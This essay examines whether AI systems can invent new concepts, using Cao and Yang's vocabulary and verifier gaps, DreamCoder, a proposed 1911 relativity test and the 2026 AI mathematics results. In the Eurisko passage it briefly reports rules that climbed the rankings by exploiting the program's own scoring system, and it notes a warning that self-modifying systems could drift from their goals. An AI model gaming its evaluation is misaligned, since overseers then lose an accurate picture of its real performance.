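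Whether a system needs a concept also depends on how much it can search. A system that could try programs up to 60 bits long, about a million times as many, would solve the third task without the stored procedure. Mathematical definitions work the same way. Any proof that uses a defined term can be rewritten, at greater length, without it. Definitions therefore never make more theorems provable, but they can make proofs short enough to find. A machine that searches much faster than people may need fewer new concepts to solve the same problems.

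### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang use the term "vocabulary gap" for the difficulty of inventing concepts and keeping them for later use. They imagine a model that has never learned mathematics and sees five apples, seven chairs and three people, and they ask whether it would form the concept of number and apply it to new scenes. They write that no current system does this, but they report no test of this claim. The standard is also high, since people who grow up without number words struggle with exact quantities too.

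They add that a model may invent a useful abstraction during a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. GPT-6 Astra, released less than two months after their paper, partly fits this description. It devised a notation for each ARC-AGI-3 game, and ARC Prize found that it sometimes wrote small software libraries. These tools probably saved more work over later turns than they took to create, but each was used for only one game.

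The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging which new concepts are worth keeping. Sometimes the standard is clear but slow to apply, as when a drug needs years of trials. In the harder case, the problems that would show a concept's value cannot be stated without it. Before Claude Shannon defined information as a measurable quantity, for example, nobody could ask how many bits a telephone line could carry. Cao and Yang think science partly solves this problem by letting many curious people pursue ideas with no obvious use, so that the community can discover later which ones matter.

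Physics in 2026 shows how much depends on being able to check answers. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published. Each would take a leading specialist about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3, and found errors in some of the human answers. Raju does not plan a second version, because harder questions would be open research problems with no known answers to check against.

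According to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), some researchers say they have used Astra to work out a new approach to quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics. No experiment or computer can currently check this approach. Huxiu also reports that AI has made no generally recognised major discovery in physics. That may be partly because physicists take a long time to recognise one.

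Cao and Yang use the two gaps to rank systems by how much they can change on their own.

| Level | What the system can change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: it answers within a given frame | Ordinary AI assistants |
| 1 | Its answers, which it improves against a fixed test | AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms |
| 2 | Its answers and some of its concepts, while people supply the field and the tests | DreamCoder, AI systems that propose research |
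| 3 | Its concepts and its standards for judging them | None |

### Programs that build their own concepts

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, is the clearest example of a machine that expands its own vocabulary. It solves tasks by writing programs, in repeated cycles. If its tasks were to draw shapes, a cycle might go as follows.

1. It solves some tasks. It draws a square by going forward and turning 90 degrees four times, and a triangle by going forward and turning 120 degrees three times.
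2. It looks for fragments that recur in its solutions. Both programs repeat "go forward, turn" until they have turned a full circle, so it stores a general procedure for drawing a figure with any number of equal sides.
3. It updates the model that guides its search, so that it will try the new procedure on suitable tasks.
4. It uses the larger vocabulary on harder tasks. A ring of hexagons, which would have needed a long program, now takes a few calls to the stored procedure.

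Nobody gave DreamCoder the concept of a regular polygon, which could meet both of Cao and Yang's conditions. They concede that machines can already do a limited version of what they ask for. But people supplied DreamCoder's programming language, tasks and test of success, and Cao and Yang want a system that can do the same across many kinds of problem.

The polygon procedure is also just a combination of commands the program already had. This makes inventing concepts hard to separate from recombining them, because neither condition depends on where a concept came from. A concept qualifies by shortening many solutions and bringing new ones within reach, whether it is a combination of existing concepts or wholly original.

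People can easily overestimate a machine's inventiveness. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician, which altered small programs at random, kept those that its rules rated as interesting, and seemed to come up with one mathematical concept after another. Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained that much of this success came from the programming language, Lisp, in which random changes often produced something mathematically meaningful.

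Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was an early attempt to close the verifier gap because it could also revise its own rules, including those that judged which ideas to pursue. But some rules rose in the rankings by exploiting the scoring system without leading to good ideas. Cao and Yang suggest judging new concepts provisionally, for instance by how much they compress, and correcting the estimate whenever real results arrive. They also warn that a system able to rewrite its own standards could drift from its original goals, so its builders would need to include human oversight and limits on self-modification from the start.

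### Could a machine have found general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more dramatic test, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Tom Zahavy, whom Cao and Yang cite, argues that language models struggle with this kind of leap.

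If the system succeeded, it could not have copied the answer. Its theory would also clearly meet Cao and Yang's conditions, since the idea that matter curves space and time has helped physicists explain Mercury's orbit, black holes and the expansion of the universe. But by 1911 mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Someone could describe general relativity as a combination of these, so success would not settle whether the system had invented a concept or recombined known ones.

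What the test showed would also depend on how the researchers ran it. If they asked for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, they would be supplying the question, and finding that question was part of Einstein's achievement. If the system proposed ten thousand theories and a physicist picked out the right one, the system would not have shown that it could recognize the right theory itself. A stricter test would require the system to choose its own best theory using the evidence available at the time. That would be possible, because astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

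Failing the test would show much less. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training, so the system might know too little. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory, and Einstein needed about eight years after his first idea about gravity and acceleration. The test is better suited to detecting genius than to deciding whether a machine's abilities are as broad as an ordinary person's.

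ARC Prize faces a similar problem in planning its tests of open-ended innovation. Cao and Yang's criteria suggest one possible design, in which a system works through a long series of varied problems and keeps whatever concepts it finds useful. The examiners then delete one concept at a time and see whether the system becomes slower or fails at problems it could previously solve. This would measure many small inventions without requiring anyone to recognise a masterpiece, but it would show a concept's value only for problems the examiners had thought of.

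### Did the proofs of 2026 contain new concepts?

Mathematics provides the most evidence about what AI can do with hard open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. If solving such problems takes new concepts, either AI invented some or the problems needed fewer than people thought.

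Counterexamples, which can require only a search for one odd case, were a minority of the AI results. djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 78 of 372, for the problems in OpenAI's October release.

These figures show that AI is not limited to counterexamples, but they are weak evidence about whether it invents new concepts, which has to be judged from individual results. Hyperbolic geometry is a counterexample to the claim that Euclid's parallel axiom follows from the others, and few discoveries have done more to change how mathematicians think, while a long proof may use only familiar methods.

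One paper in OpenAI's release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a line down the middle of a strip. OpenAI's model proved that none lies in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, where nobody had been able to exclude them. Leech and colleagues note that the proof contains a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after filtering some out. But OpenAI's paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds like recombination. Four other papers in the release cite it, and outside work already builds on it. This shows that the theorem is useful, but mathematicians would have to use the sieve on other problems before it counted as a useful new concept.

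Another result in the release shows how a machine can solve a problem without a missing concept that people thought they needed. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. To extend this to fractions, they looked for a suitable formula that would pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. With such a formula, any algorithm for fractions would also answer the question about whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody found one, but OpenAI's model settled the question for fractions without it.

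The fullest expert examination is of OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. Huxiu reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that people regard it as confirming what physicists already assumed. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the committee of five experts who checked the proof, complain in their November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. The statement is about correctness and credit, so it is only indirect evidence about concepts, but it suggests that much of the framework came from people.

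The statement also describes a small verifier gap in a field where computers can check every step. A computer confirmed that the proof was valid, but the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. So people still had to judge whether a formal definition captured the intended idea, and mathematicians make a similar judgement when deciding whether to adopt a new concept.

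On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes the result as four pages of text and 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. This length is weak evidence that the proof lacks good concepts. A good concept shortens whatever depends on it, but formal proofs also spell out steps that mathematicians skip, and nobody may have tried to shorten this one. The code might also contain new concepts that no person has noticed yet.

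Experts disagree about how to describe what AI has contributed to mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) credits all 372 results in the October release with "clever new ideas" and is confident that mathematicians who understood them could put them to new uses. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) lists creating concepts and organising a theory among the indispensable human contributions to a paper. But Guo wrote this in August, and such judgements have quickly become outdated. That same month, in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier (2026) still considered AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians.

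Others think proofs are the wrong place to look for new concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls that the proof of his best theorem felt so obvious that he added the result to a talk at the last minute. If a theorem can be excellent and easy to prove, the difficulty of its proof is a poor measure of the ideas behind it. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes human understanding as the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs as its residue. By that standard, a machine could invent a concept and still contribute nothing until people understood it. The standard may explain why people value mathematics, but it cannot serve as a test of the machine's intelligence.

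A better sign of invention would be new problems worth solving. Negative numbers, for example, led people to ask what their square roots could be. Willison (2026) quotes a comment in which the mathematician Terence Tao worries that people are mining the supply of good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". A system that created concepts as fruitful as negative numbers would add to that supply. The 2026 results mostly answer questions that people had already posed, and there has been little time to see what they lead to.

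### Would most people fail the requirement?

Few people ever invent a lasting concept, so if general intelligence required it, most people would not be generally intelligent. That would be absurd, because people are the usual measure of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, who could get full marks without ever inventing a concept like entropy or the gene.

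One reply is that the requirement applies to humanity as a whole. Cao and Yang describe invention as the work of communities and civilisations, and a company could likewise run a million copies of a model. But a million copies are less varied than a million people, since even different models often come up with nearly the same invention. The reply also means that the requirement no longer applies to individuals. If a single person can be generally intelligent without inventing lasting concepts, because others do it, the same should be true of a single machine.

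A more promising claim is that every person has the potential to invent concepts. Potential is hard to test in people who never use it, but ordinary people invent small concepts all the time. A family may have its own word for the drawer for things that belong nowhere else. An experienced waiter may form an idea of the kind of customer who will complain about the bill, and learn to head off the complaint. Cao and Yang's two conditions require only that a concept be useful across a family of problems the person faces. It need not be famous, permanent or new to the world. Most people could meet this requirement, and so could DreamCoder within its narrow field.

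A system at Cao and Yang's top level must do much more. It decides which problems to pursue, carries its inventions from one field to another and revises its own standards of success. Most people do some of this in their own lives, but very few do it in a way that changes a science, so it is a more natural requirement for a machine that surpasses people. Edward Hughes and colleagues, whom Cao and Yang cite in support, in fact argue that open-ended invention is essential for superhuman intelligence.

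ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires a system to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, falls somewhere in between. If this means the skills that nearly everyone can learn, inventing lasting concepts is not among them. If it includes anything any human has done, an AGI would also have to invent concepts as Einstein did.
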